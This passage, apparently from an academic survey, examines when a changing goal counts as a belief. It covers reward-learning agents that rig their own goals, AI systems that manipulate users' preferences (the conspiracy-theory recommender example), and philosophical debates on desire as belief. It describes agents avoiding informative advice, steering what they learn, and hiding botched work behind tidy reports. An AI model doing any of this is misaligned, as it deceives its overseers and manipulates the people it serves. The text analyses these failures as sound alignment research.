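In an assistance game, the robot's estimate of θ is a belief partly because nothing the robot does can change θ. The designers assume this, but the assumption fails for many machines that learn their goals. A machine that learns its goal by asking people may be able to choose whom to ask. Its goal then responds to what it observes, as a belief does, but the machine influences what it observes.

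*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that help to distinguish finding out a goal from choosing one. These definitions are the best available answer to the worry that any change of goal can count as learning, because some goals that respond to observation lack these properties.

### A child who asks a parent

An agent takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each. The complete record of these actions and observations is its history, h. An environment, μ, determines the probability of each observation given the actions and observations before it. The agent starts with a prior, ξ, over environments. A reward function, R, assigns a number to every complete history. A *reward-learning process*, ρ, assigns each reward function a probability P(R | h, ρ) given a complete history.

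In the running example, a child torn between banking and medicine asks one parent which to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Success comes more easily in banking, so the child gets a reward of 10 under the banker reward function R_B and 1 under the doctor reward function R_D, whichever parent it asks. There are four possible environments, one for each combination of answers the mother and father would give.

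Armstrong and colleagues draw this as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Arrows run from the child's policy to its action, from the action and the environment to the parent's answer, and from the resulting history to the reward function. The child's own policy is therefore among the causes of its goal. In the diagram they would prefer, an arrow runs directly from the environment to the reward function, and none runs there from the history. Asking a question then affects what the child knows about its goal but not the goal itself.

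They call a process *uninfluenceable* if it could have come from the preferred diagram. This requires a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every R and h

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ),

where the sum runs over environments. The last factor is an ordinary credence about the environment, which the agent updates by conditionalization, and every change in its goal comes from there.

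Let e_ρ(h) be the expected reward function after history h, the average of the candidates weighted by P(R | h, ρ). A process has the weaker property of being *unriggable* if, from any point on, the average of e_ρ over the histories that might follow is the same whatever policy the agent adopts. The child always adopts its goal by the same rule, but whether the rule has these properties depends on what the parents are likely to say.

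| What the child expects | Average goal if it asks its mother | Average goal if it asks its father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say banker or both say doctor, with equal odds | half R_B, half R_D | half R_B, half R_D | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations equally likely | half R_B, half R_D | half R_B, half R_D | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother certain to say banker, father doctor | R_B | R_D | riggable |

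When the parents are sure to agree, η can assign R_B to the environment in which both say banker and R_D to the one in which both say doctor. The child can then learn which environment it is in by asking either parent.

When the parents' answers are independent, no η will work. Suppose one did. If the child asks its mother and she says banker, two equally likely environments remain, one in which the father would say banker and one in which he would say doctor. The child is now certain of R_B, so P(R_B | η, μ) must average 1 across the two. No probability exceeds 1, so it must be 1 in both, including the one in which the father would say doctor. If the child asks its father instead and he says doctor, the same reasoning gives R_D a probability of 1 in every environment in which he says doctor, including the one in which the mother would say banker. R_B and R_D cannot both be certain in that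 environment, so η does not exist, and when the parents disagree there is no fact about the right career for the child to discover.

In the third row, the child picks its goal by picking whom to ask. It will ask its mother, because a banker gets 10 and a doctor gets 1. Suppose asking her lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her and gets 9, although asking the father would give 1 more under each reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an agent to sacrifice reward with certainty by the standard of every goal it might acquire. Every riggable process would do so under some relabelling of the reward functions.

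### Why a steady average does not prevent steering

Uninfluenceable processes are always unriggable, and the proof is short. Start from a partial history h_m and a policy π, and let e_η(μ) be the average reward function that η assigns to environment μ. The expected reward function at the end is, on average,

Σ P(h | h_m, π, ξ) e_ρ(h) = Σ P(h | h_m, π, ξ) Σ P(μ | h, ξ) e_η(μ) = Σ P(μ | h_m, ξ) e_η(μ).

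The outer sums in the first two expressions run over complete histories, and the other sums run over environments. The last step uses the martingale property of the agent's credences in μ. The result does not contain π, so it does not depend on the policy.

For any unriggable process, we can call this common average e_ρ(h_m), the expected reward function so far. If the agent now takes action a and observes o,

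e_ρ(h_m) = Σ P(o | h_m, a, ξ) e_ρ(h_m a o),

where the sum runs over observations. This is the martingale property again, applied to a whole reward function. Like Cooke's restriction on commuters' tastes, it must hold for every action the agent could take. A child with independent parents expects a reward of 5.5 before asking, the average of 10 and 1, and the same average whichever parent it turns to.

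An agent can satisfy this property and still manipulate its goal. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the rewards, so that it gets a reward if its opponent wins instead. Its chance of being rewarded for a white win is 1/2 whether it swaps or not, so the process is unriggable. But the agent should swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

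Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had already found this gap. His agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses, that baking cakes is right and that causing deaths is right. It can produce three units of the easier option or one of the harder, and it will learn which is easier before it acts. Without advice, it will produce three units of the easier option, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Suppose it knows that a reliable adviser, if asked, would say that the harder option is right. After that advice it would produce one unit of the harder option, for a utility of 1. It therefore prefers not to ask, even though its average credence in each hypothesis is 0.5 either way.

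Armstrong's remedy is to require a steady average conditional on every other fact as well. If k is any fact and C(u) means that u is the correct utility function, then for every action a

E[P(C(u) | k, a)] = P(C(u) | k).

The chess player does not meet this stricter condition. Given that the coin lands heads, its probability of wanting white to win is 1 if it leaves the rewards alone and 0 if it swaps them. Armstrong admits that he does not know how to build an agent that meets the condition, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

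### Turning an influenced goal into a fact

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to undo much of this work. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process, defined on a set of environments with its own prior, gives the same expected reward function after every history. Because the new prior also predicts the same observations as the old one, the two processes have the same best policies.

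For the child with independent parents, the original four environments are enough, as long as η can assign mixtures of the two careers.

| Answers the parents would give | Reward function that η assigns | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Both banker | 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D | 14.5 |
| One of each | 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D | 5.5 |
| Both doctor | 1.5 R_D − 0.5 R_B | −3.5 |

If the mother says banker, the child is equally likely to be in the first row or the second. The average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10, the same reward that R_B gives. If she says doctor, the average of 5.5 and −3.5 is 1, the same reward that R_D gives. The earlier proof does not apply because it required η to reproduce the probability of each reward function, and this η reproduces only their average.

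So the redescription objection applies again, at least to unriggable processes. We can say that the child, and even the chess player, were always finding out facts about their rewards. This resembles the case of Jo, the café customer whose changing taste for kombucha looked like the discovery of a fixed taste.

The drawback of the redescription is easier to see here than in Jo's case. Nobody in the story has the goal 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D, under which the child would do best as a banker who actively dislikes what doctors value. The assignment also isn't unique. Assigning 2R_B when both parents say banker, 2R_D when both say doctor, and nothing when they disagree would work equally well. If there is a fact about the child's goal, only one assignment should be correct, but the child cannot tell which from its observations.

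In a variant, both parents write down their answers, the child chooses whose to follow, and it then sees both. The child then knows exactly which of the four environments it is in, so its goal cannot be an average over several. The theorem still holds, but only if the prior includes twelve more environments, which Armstrong and colleagues call impossible because the child's choice changes what its parents have already written. Their oddities cancel out on average, so the enlarged prior still predicts what the child will see, but anyone who uses it to say that the child is learning has to include possibilities that the child knows are not real.

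The theorem therefore revives the objection for someone who only observes behaviour, but not for someone who knows how the learning process works and which environments are possible. Even a riggable process doesn't answer the objection for the observer, because an agent with such a process maximizes one fixed function throughout, as Dewey's value learner does. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from that function whether the process was riggable, so they judge the learning process itself rather than the behaviour it produces.

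The definition of uninfluenceable also rules out goals that the agent sets for itself, but it doesn't require the fact that determines the reward to matter to anyone. The lamp machine can meet it. If nothing the machine does affects its lamp, η can assign the paperclip reward to environments with a red lamp and the staple reward to those with a green one. Armstrong acknowledges this in his earlier paper, where he uses "moral fact" for any fact that designers have programmed an agent to treat as relevant to its values.

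### Robots that ask too much or too little

To see how influenceable agents behave, Armstrong and colleagues put the career example on a four-by-three grid. The father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east. Money lies just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under R_D, and each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent reaches determines its goal. Until then, it gives each reward function a probability of one half.

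They compared this standard agent with a *counterfactual* one, whose goal is whatever it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. For a default policy π, the new rule is

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ),

with the sum over complete histories. This makes any reward-learning process uninfluenceable, because η_π depends only on the environment. The idea is easiest to see with a reward function in an envelope. An agent that must maximize the reward function someone wrote there an hour ago has something to find out. An agent that must maximize whatever the envelope contains an hour from now can write its own. The problem disappears if the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but the note tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

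On the grid, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so the correct career was the one she would name. Both agents learned by trial and error over 1,000 runs. The table gives the value of the policy each one settled on.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Value by its own estimate | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
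| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks its father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, either answer equally likely | Asks its father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the mother's answer is certain, and the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent makes a five-turn trip to hear an answer it could already predict, because only hearing the answer changes its goal. In the second row, the standard agent could predict that either parent would say doctor, so it avoids them both and goes for the money while its goal is still half banker. Someone with a belief about the right career would behave differently in both cases, because if she knew what a reliable adviser would say, she would already believe it.

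The third row has a subtler fault. The standard agent asks its father because he is closer, and its expected goal is the same as if it had asked its mother. But the parents disagree half the time, and when they do, the agent pursues the wrong career.

The counterfactual agent's advantage depends on the designers' having chosen to treat the mother as the authority. If the default had been to walk to the father, the standard agent in the third row would have been asking the right person. The repair gives the agent a fact to learn, but the designers have to choose which fact. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers must work out a good deal in advance.

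### When the machine can change the person

A machine could also leave its own learning rule alone and change the person it is learning about. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by modifying the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent choosing actions as the state of the world changes. In their *dynamic reward* version, an action a taken in state s, by a machine serving a person with parameter θ, leads to a new state and a new parameter with probability

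T(s', θ' | s, θ, a).

Each parameter value θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can score any event, including events that happen when the person has a different θ. A person can therefore disapprove now of something she would welcome later.

In one example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. After one exposure, he values being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops, his original values return. The totals over three steps are as follows.

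| | Judged by Bob as he was | Judged by Bob the conspiracy theorist | Judged by Bob at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | −300 | 300 | 100 |

A recommender system that adds up a user's clicks as they happen maximizes the quantity in the last column. It has an incentive to convert Bob once it looks at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a finite, deterministic case in which an action can permanently switch a person from one reward function to another. If the long-run average reward is higher after the switch than it could be without it, every policy that maximizes the running total over a long enough period makes the switch.

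Shortening the system's planning horizon does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait earns reward immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system that considers only the next step will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Making the system follow a person's initial wishes is not enough either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximizes his initial reward function pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, so it continues to optimize for a value of θ that it has caused him to abandon.

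Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have, so in Bob's case the agent can only do nothing.

### Preferences, beliefs and moods in one parameter

Bob has acquired false beliefs, but the model leaves open whether his goals have changed too. Its θ stands for a person's whole "cognitive state", including preferences, beliefs and emotions, because current methods of learning rewards from people do not separate these. For example, they may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call it a change of reward function if only the person's beliefs about the world had changed. But they leave the framework neutral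 because they expect separating the two kinds of change will often be too hard.

What the system should do depends on why Bob wants to see conspiracy theories. If he wants to see them only because he thinks they are true, the system could act on the wishes he would have if his beliefs were accurate. But if he has come to enjoy them for their own sake, correcting his beliefs would not restore his old wishes.

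We also cannot determine from the mathematics which change is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise when she is tired but is glad of the nudges once she is energized. Her case has the same states, actions, transitions and rewards as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and not of converting Bob. We can rewrite either case with one fixed reward function by including the whole history in the state and giving the reward at the end. But we must decide which of Bob's or Diana's selves to serve before we can write that function.

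Later work has started to divide θ into parts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a human evaluator an explicit belief function, which turns what she observes into probabilities for what the AI system did. Her score is the average value of those possibilities, weighted by probability. Suppose a finished job is worth 10 to her and a botched one is worth 0. If a tidy report makes her 90% sure that the job is finished, she gives a score of 9, even if the system botched the job and wrote the report to hide it. A designer who knows her belief function can attribute the 9 to what she thought had happened rather than conclude that she likes botched jobs.

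Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build the division into the dynamics of their model, which tracks the world x, a person's preferences θ and her beliefs b separately. A system's action can change all three. They think a system that had to never do worse than inaction would usually end up doing nothing, and they propose limits on how a system may change people instead. One is that a person should endorse the outcome by the preferences she ends up with. Bob the conspiracy theorist would pass that test, but they also call for safeguards against manipulation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) places the proposal in a wider criticism of alignment methods that treat values as static, including personal assistants that pursue whatever preferences they currently infer.

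Using separate symbols for preferences and beliefs does not let an observer tell them apart. Kanwal and Tran say that the system must infer both from behaviour, feedback and language, and Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a limit on what can be inferred from behaviour alone. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and she may misperceive the results. If she perceives a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, an option that succeeds at rate m seems to her to succeed at rate um + v(1 − m).

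Suppose a user notices every success but counts half of all failures as successes. Options that work 80% and 50% of the time then seem to her to work 90% and 75% of the time. An unbiased user with the same prior and the same way of choosing would choose in exactly the same pattern if the options really worked 90% and 75% of the time. Watching the choices, for any length of time, would therefore not change an observer's odds between the two explanations.

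Interfering can help an observer tell whether a user is biased. Biechy and colleagues consider a user with confirmation bias, who discounts an option's failures more heavily the more confident she is in it. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user who was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it. The drawback is that the experiment makes things go badly for the user. It can also fail to detect simpler biases. A user who only overlooks some successes would still notice every forced failure, so she would respond just as an unbiased user does.

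### What a changing goal needs to be a belief

A goal state that changes with observation is a belief only if there is a fact it can be right or wrong about. The agent's actions must not determine that fact, and the fact must exist in the environments that are actually possible, not just in extra ones added to make the description work. The case of the child whose parents disagree fails this test. The lamp machine shows that the fact must also matter beyond the agent's own programming, as a human's preferences do in an assistance game.

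The state must respond to any evidence that bears on that fact, however the evidence arrives. The robot on the grid could predict its mother's answer but still had to go and hear it, so its state tracked a conversation rather than a fact about careers.

An agent can have no incentive to steer its goal and still not be learning what that goal should be. Armstrong's 2015 paper describes an *indifferent* agent that maximizes one utility function, u, until a signal tells it to maximize another, v. At the switch, it receives a compensating constant that makes its expected total the same whether or not the signal gets through, so it has no reason to block the signal or bring it about. But until the signal comes, it would sacrifice everything v values for a tiny gain in u. An agent that thought v might be correct would already give v some weight. A belief about a goal has to guide choices before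 the evidence arrives, by having the agent average over the goals that might be correct.

By these standards, one assistant can both learn what Bob wants and change it. Its estimate of what he wanted this morning can be a belief about its goal, since nothing it does now can change what he wanted then. It may also accurately predict that he will want conspiracy theories tomorrow, and that prediction is a belief too. But if the assistant causes that want and then serves it, the change in what it pursues tomorrow will be its own doing rather than a discovery.

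## Whether a desire can be a belief about value

An assistance-game robot makes 90 paperclips because it believes its owner would value them. Some philosophers think that human desire works in much the same way, and that to want something is to believe it is good. If so, evidence about what is good should change even people's ultimate desires, and the evidence test would classify desires as beliefs.

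Hume opposed the view that a desire can be a belief about value when he called reason the slave of the passions. In *Desire as belief II* (1996), the philosopher David Lewis takes Hume to mean that belief serves desire, in that we act in ways we believe will serve what we value. Lewis had tried in 1988 to prove that the view Hume opposed conflicts with Bayesian learning, and the 1996 paper gives a simpler proof.

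### Lewis's argument

Let C(A) be an agent's credence in a proposition A, and V(A) how much she values A's being true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis supposes that for every A there is a second proposition, A° (pronounced "A halo"), that A is good. The *Desire-as-Belief thesis* is that every rational agent satisfies

V(A) = C(A°).

Lewis adds a premise known as *invariance*, that learning A does not change how much the agent values A. V measures how good A would be, not how much anyone longs for it, so invariance can hold even though people stop longing for what they already have. Invariance is a special case of the rule for derived desires, U_new(A) = U_old(A and E). If the evidence E is A itself, then "A and E" is just A, and its value stays the same. Schwarz's *A note on the scaling of desirability* derives invariance this way by assuming that the agent's values for complete worlds stay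 fixed.

Once the agent has learned A, her credence in A° is C(A° given A), and the thesis requires her value for A to equal that credence. Since her value for A has not changed, C(A° given A) must equal C(A°). A and A° must therefore be independent under every credence function the agent may come to have.

Ordinary learning breaks this independence. Suppose Mara has applied for a posting abroad. Her credence that she will get it (A) is 0.5, her credence that getting it would be good (A°) is 0.4, and the two are independent. A friend who knows both the selection committee and the posting then tells her that either she will get it or it would have been good. This rules out the last row of the table, and Mara divides each of the other credences by 0.7, their total.

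| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| She gets the posting and it is good | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| She gets it and it is not good | 0.3 | 0.429 |
| She doesn't get it but it would have been good | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| She doesn't get it and it would not have been good | 0.3 | 0 |

Her credence in A° has risen from 0.4 to about 0.57, but her credence in A° given A is still 0.4, because the first two rows have grown in the same proportion. Under the thesis, she must now value the posting at 0.57, and then at 0.4 as soon as she hears that she has got it. This change violates invariance.

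The same thing happens whenever both credences lie strictly between 0 and 1. Lewis concludes that a rational agent cannot both conditionalize and satisfy the thesis, and he keeps conditionalization. Hájek and Pettit (2004) add in *Desire Beyond Belief* that requiring V(A) only to be close to C(A°) doesn't help, because the gap can be large. If Mara had started with credences of 0.1 in both propositions, her friend's news would have raised C(A°) to about 0.53 and left C(A° given A) at 0.1.

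### Letting "good" change its reference

Lewis's proof assumes that A° is the same proposition before and after the news. Hájek and Pettit drop this assumption. They let "good" work somewhat like "here", so that its reference depends on the speaker's state of mind. After the news, Mara's sentence "the posting is good" could express a narrower proposition, true throughout the first row of the table but in only 40% of the third. Her credence in this new proposition is 0.286 + 0.114 = 0.4, and it is also 0.4 given A, so the change of proposition makes the equation hold again.

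Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy. He argued that if we may pick a new A° for each state of mind, we can almost always find some proposition with the right credence, but we have no reason to call it the proposition that A is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that some theories of ethics do supply a reason. On the theory G. E. Moore called subjectivism, a person who calls something good is reporting her own approval of it. On another, an option is right for a person if it maximizes expected goodness by her own credences, so the reference of "right" changes as she learns. A familiar objection to subjectivism is that if each of us reports only our own approval, we never really disagree about what is good. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has made a mistake.

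The subjectivist version preserves the equation but does little to make desire a kind of belief. Mara's belief that the posting is good becomes a belief about her own approval. News about the posting can change that belief only by changing what she approves of, so the belief reflects her desire and cannot constitute it. The version about rightness does better, because facts about the posting bear on its expected goodness. But Humeans already accept that evidence changes an option's expected value. Hájek and Pettit themselves suggest that Hume was separating desires from beliefs about a world independent of desire, and that Lewis's results may support him on that point.

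### Rejecting invariance

*Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2016) argues that invariance is inconsistent with the standard formulation of Jeffrey's decision theory, the theory that Lewis used. A 2015 draft of the paper explains that Jeffrey measured a proposition's value as news and gave the tautology, which is never news, a constant value of 0. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day won't be excited to learn that she will. Once Mara knows that she has the posting, it is no longer news, and its value falls to 0 however much she valued it before.

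Schwarz replies that only the zero of the scale has moved. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, with values of 1 and −1, and an agent learns that the second is actual. If the values of worlds stay fixed, that world is still worth −1, and the tautology is now worth −1 too. If the tautology has to stay at 0, that world is now worth 0. Schwarz thinks neither answer is wrong, and compares the choice to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If each of two things is worth $5 to you, you would pay $5 for the second after getting the first, which fits a scale whose zero moves. How happy you would be to learn that you have both fits a scale whose zero is fixed.

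Lewis's own defence of invariance was that a fully specified possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good, so an agent can value the possibility by that hypothesis rather than by her own opinions. He would highly value a world in which pain was the only good and everyone was about to suffer excruciating, everlasting pain, although he gave that world negligible credence. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* objects that this requires propositions that are about their own goodness. The draft describes an alternative in which each possibility pairs a factual world with an evaluative one, so that factual propositions have halos but propositions about goodness do not.

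This blocks Lewis's defence, but invariance still follows if the values of the paired worlds stay fixed. On a fixed scale, an agent could escape his argument only by revising those values when she learns something. That would change her ultimate desires, so rejecting invariance in this stronger sense also means rejecting the asymmetry behind the evidence test.

The draft also has an argument against the simple thesis that doesn't involve learning. Two friends fall overboard, and you are 95% sure that it would be good if the first were saved. You also think that saving both would be twice as desirable as saving one. The thesis would then require a credence of 1.9 that saving both is good. To keep that credence from exceeding 1, your credence that saving the first is good could be at most 0.5. With six friends in the water, it could be at most 1/6. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*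 (Byrne and Hájek 1997) proposes two ways to escape Lewis's result. One is to base the thesis on causal decision theory, and the other is to say that the result applies only to extremely idealized agents. The example also counts against versions of the thesis that take the first route.

### Conditional belief and degrees of value

The friends overboard show that belief in goodness needs to allow for degrees. Mara's case shows that the belief should be conditional on A. In 1989 Huw Price proposed the conditional version,

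V(A) = C(A° given A).

Under this equation, Mara values the posting at 0.4 both before and after her friend's news. Learning that she has got the posting does not change the value either, because her credence was already conditional on getting it. The equation is therefore compatible with both conditionalization and invariance.

Lewis did not claim to refute this version. He argued that it amounts to

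V(A) = C(G given A),

where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. All rational people with the same beliefs would then have the same desires, and Lewis wanted a version of anti-Humeanism that let them differ. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, answers that this follows only if G is the same for everyone. Each person could have her own G as a yardstick for measuring outcomes, in which case two people could agree on every fact and still want different things.

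Campbell also argues that the original thesis, properly understood, already makes C(A°) a conditional credence. But Lewis had earlier argued that no systematic rule can supply a proposition whose probability always matches a given conditional probability. Campbell replies that Lewis's results are controversial. Price's equation doesn't depend on those results being wrong, because it uses the conditional credence directly.

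To allow for degrees, let Gᵢ be the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that a rational person's desire for something equals its expected goodness:

V(A) = Σ i × C(Gᵢ given A).

This is ordinary expected utility with uncertainty about value. In Jeffrey's formula, V(A) is the average of V(A and Gᵢ), weighted by C(Gᵢ given A). If the agent values each world by how good it is, V(A and Gᵢ) equals i, and the two formulas are the same.

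Suppose Mara thinks that the world in which she gets the posting might be good to degree 10, 4 or −6, with credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The posting is worth 3 + 1.6 − 1.8 = 2.8 to her. She then learns that her colleagues there would be kind, and her credences become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The posting is now worth 5 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 6 to her. The evidence has changed how much she wants the posting, but not the numbers 10, 4 and −6.

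An assistance-game robot does the same calculation with its reward parameter. Lewis's result rules out equating the value of a batch with the agent's credence in a single proposition that the batch is good. The robot never equates them, so its desires can depend on its beliefs about value without conflicting with Lewis's result.

Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. If "good to degree i" describes a world that the agent herself values at i, Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's, so someone who accepts Jeffrey's theory would have to give up one of the other conditions.

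Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept the formula. They disagree about what makes a world good to degree i, but the agent's choices are compatible with both accounts. For a Humean, people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, so applying the evidence test reveals an ordinary fixed utility function underneath the changing credences. For an anti-Humean, a world's goodness does not ultimately depend on anyone's desires, and the agent's only fixed feature is a policy of valuing worlds by how good they are. Her beliefs then contain almost everything specific about what she wants.

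### Gregory's case for desires as beliefs about reasons

Lewis's argument is about ideally rational agents with precise credences. Whether actual human desires are beliefs is a question for both psychology and decision theory. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Alex Gregory (2017) holds that they are, but leaves Lewis's objection for another occasion. On Gregory's view, wanting to do something is believing that one has a *normative reason* to do it, meaning something that counts in favour of doing it. For example, wanting to read a novel is believing there is a reason to read it, perhaps that it would be fun.

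The belief that one has a reason to read a novel can also motivate, so a single state has both directions of fit. It is supposed to fit the facts about reasons, and the world is supposed to fit it, which happens when the novel gets read. Smith's formula about contrary perceptions can still hold. A woman who sees the novel lying unread still wants to read it, but she may stop wanting to if she hears that it is dull. Its dullness bears on whether she has a reason to read it, and its being unread does not.

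Gregory argues that the view explains why desires respond to evidence. Someone who wants to vote Conservative may stop wanting to when shown that there are no good reasons for it. Someone offered a spare plane ticket to China works out whether she wants it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather. Gregory thought the trailer for *Conan the Barbarian* looked thrilling but did not much want to see the film, having heard it was terrible. *The King's Speech* looked dull, but Gregory made a point of seeing it because friends and reviewers had praised it.

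None of these examples requires an ultimate desire to change. Gregory may have wanted an enjoyable film throughout and used the reviews as evidence about which one to see. In *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?* (2018), Gregory allows that it may be controversial whether non-instrumental desires respond to deliberation, but says that instrumental ones undeniably do. Instrumental desires are derived desires, which the evidence test already predicts will respond to evidence.

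People also seem to want things that they see little reason to want. Gregory discusses Amy, a heroin addict who strongly craves the drug but believes that she has very little reason to take it. One explanation is that Amy's desire is weak but motivates her far more than it should. Another is that a compulsion moves her rather than a desire. Gregory similarly separates the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat, since a person on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting to eat. Gregory also suggests that some animals have drives but no desires.

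The distinction about hunger is plausible, but if every motive that doesn't respond to evidence is called a "drive" rather than a "desire", then desires respond to evidence by definition, and no addict could be a counterexample.

Archer, in *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, describes a case of belief without desire. Sam, a psychopath who enjoys torturing animals, takes a philosophy course that leaves him completely sure that he has a reason to stop, but he still has no desire to. Gregory has an answer for a milder case, in which Tabatha insists that she doesn't want to go to the dentist but knows that she should. Tabatha may well ring the surgery and say "I want to see the dentist today", which suggests that she only wants to avoid the pain. Sam shows no similar sign of wanting to stop.

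Gregory could reply that a belief about reasons counts as a desire only if it comes with a disposition to act, a restriction McCormack (2023) attributes to him in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*. Sam's belief would then not be a desire, so Sam would not be a counterexample. But the philosophy course gave Sam all the evidence he needed for the belief, so whether a belief about reasons is also a desire would depend on something other than evidence.

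### Desires as perceptions of value

The main rival view, which McCormack defends, compares desire to perception. On this view, when someone wants coffee, drinking it *appears* good to her, much as a wall appears red. Gregory objects that reasoning can change desires but not appearances. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still seem unequal after we measure them. But someone who realizes that a third coffee would make her feel sick may stop wanting it.

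Beliefs can sometimes affect how things look, but Gregory thinks this is the wrong kind of influence. Telling people there are snakes nearby may make vines look more like snakes, but telling them there are *no* snakes nearby might do the same. Nobody is irrational merely for seeing an illusion, whereas desires can be irrational. For example, a person might prefer taking the train to a conference to flying there, flying to staying at home, and staying at home to taking the train. These preferences make no sense together.

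McCormack replies that Gregory overstates how well desires follow evidence. The coffee drinker may still want her third cup even though she believes she won't enjoy it and it will make her sick. We expect people to give up a belief once they accept strong evidence against it, but we don't expect a craving to disappear as promptly. McCormack grants that some beliefs also persist despite strong evidence against them, so the difference is one of degree.

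The perceptual view also has to explain why desires respond to evidence at all. McCormack answers that they respond indirectly, because a desire depends on how the person represents its object through her beliefs, perceptions and imagination. A coffee drinker who remembers that she has just brushed her teeth will imagine coffee mixed with mint, and the coffee may stop seeming good. A vegan who learns that marshmallows contain gelatine may at once find them repulsive. Something similar can happen in vision. A woman who doesn't know that a certain eucalyptus species has round leaves when young and long leaves when mature sees the saplings as a different kind of tree. After a friend explains, she sees them as the same species.

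On this account, a person has a capacity to detect value in what she represents, and the capacity can misfire. It may react too readily to pleasure, or respond to a combination of features that only resembles something good. This would explain why bodily cravings are especially resistant to evidence. McCormack also allows that desires can be irrational when they fail to cohere with the rest of a person's mind. But the account could fit either outcome in the case of the third coffee. To make predictions, it would need a measure of how readily the capacity responds to pleasure that doesn't depend on which cravings persist.

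If Gregory is right, the evidence test correctly identifies desires as beliefs, so it cannot separate desires from beliefs. It can still separate a single state's role in responding to evidence about reasons from its role in moving a person to act.

If McCormack is right, desires belong to neither of the test's categories. A visual appearance can persist despite all the evidence against it, yet it is not a utility, so resistance to evidence is not enough to make a state a desire. On the perceptual view, desires also provide evidence. Wanting coffee gives a person some justification for judging that she has a reason to drink it, just as seeing a cup gives her some justification for judging that a cup is there. A new desire could then be new evidence about what is good rather than a response to evidence she already had.

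Neither side's examples refute the simpler view that evidence changes only derived desires. A fixed dislike of nausea can explain why the coffee drinker stops wanting a third cup, and a fixed objection to eating animals can explain the vegan's disgust. The view is also consistent with the coffee drinker wanting the taste but preferring, on balance, not to drink the coffee. The difficult case is someone who wanted coffee only because she expected to enjoy it, no longer expects to, and still wants it as much as before, because her derived desire has failed to follow her beliefs. Researchers can test for this pattern more directly with laboratory experiments on changing wants than with hypothetical examples.

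## How experience changes what animals and people want

Someone who wanted oysters last year and doesn't want them now may have changed in any of three ways. She may have read that sewage gets into the local beds, and so learned what eating oysters leads to. She may have tried her first oyster and learned that she dislikes the taste. Or a bad oyster may have made her ill and created a disgust for a taste she used to enjoy, rather than revealing a dislike she already had.

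Under the evidence test, the news about sewage and the first taste change only her beliefs, while the illness changes her ultimate likes. A waiter who notices only that she has stopped ordering oysters cannot tell which of these happened. An experimenter can learn more by controlling what a subject has had the chance to learn. Some of the most careful experiments of this kind use rats.

### Tasting a drink in a new state

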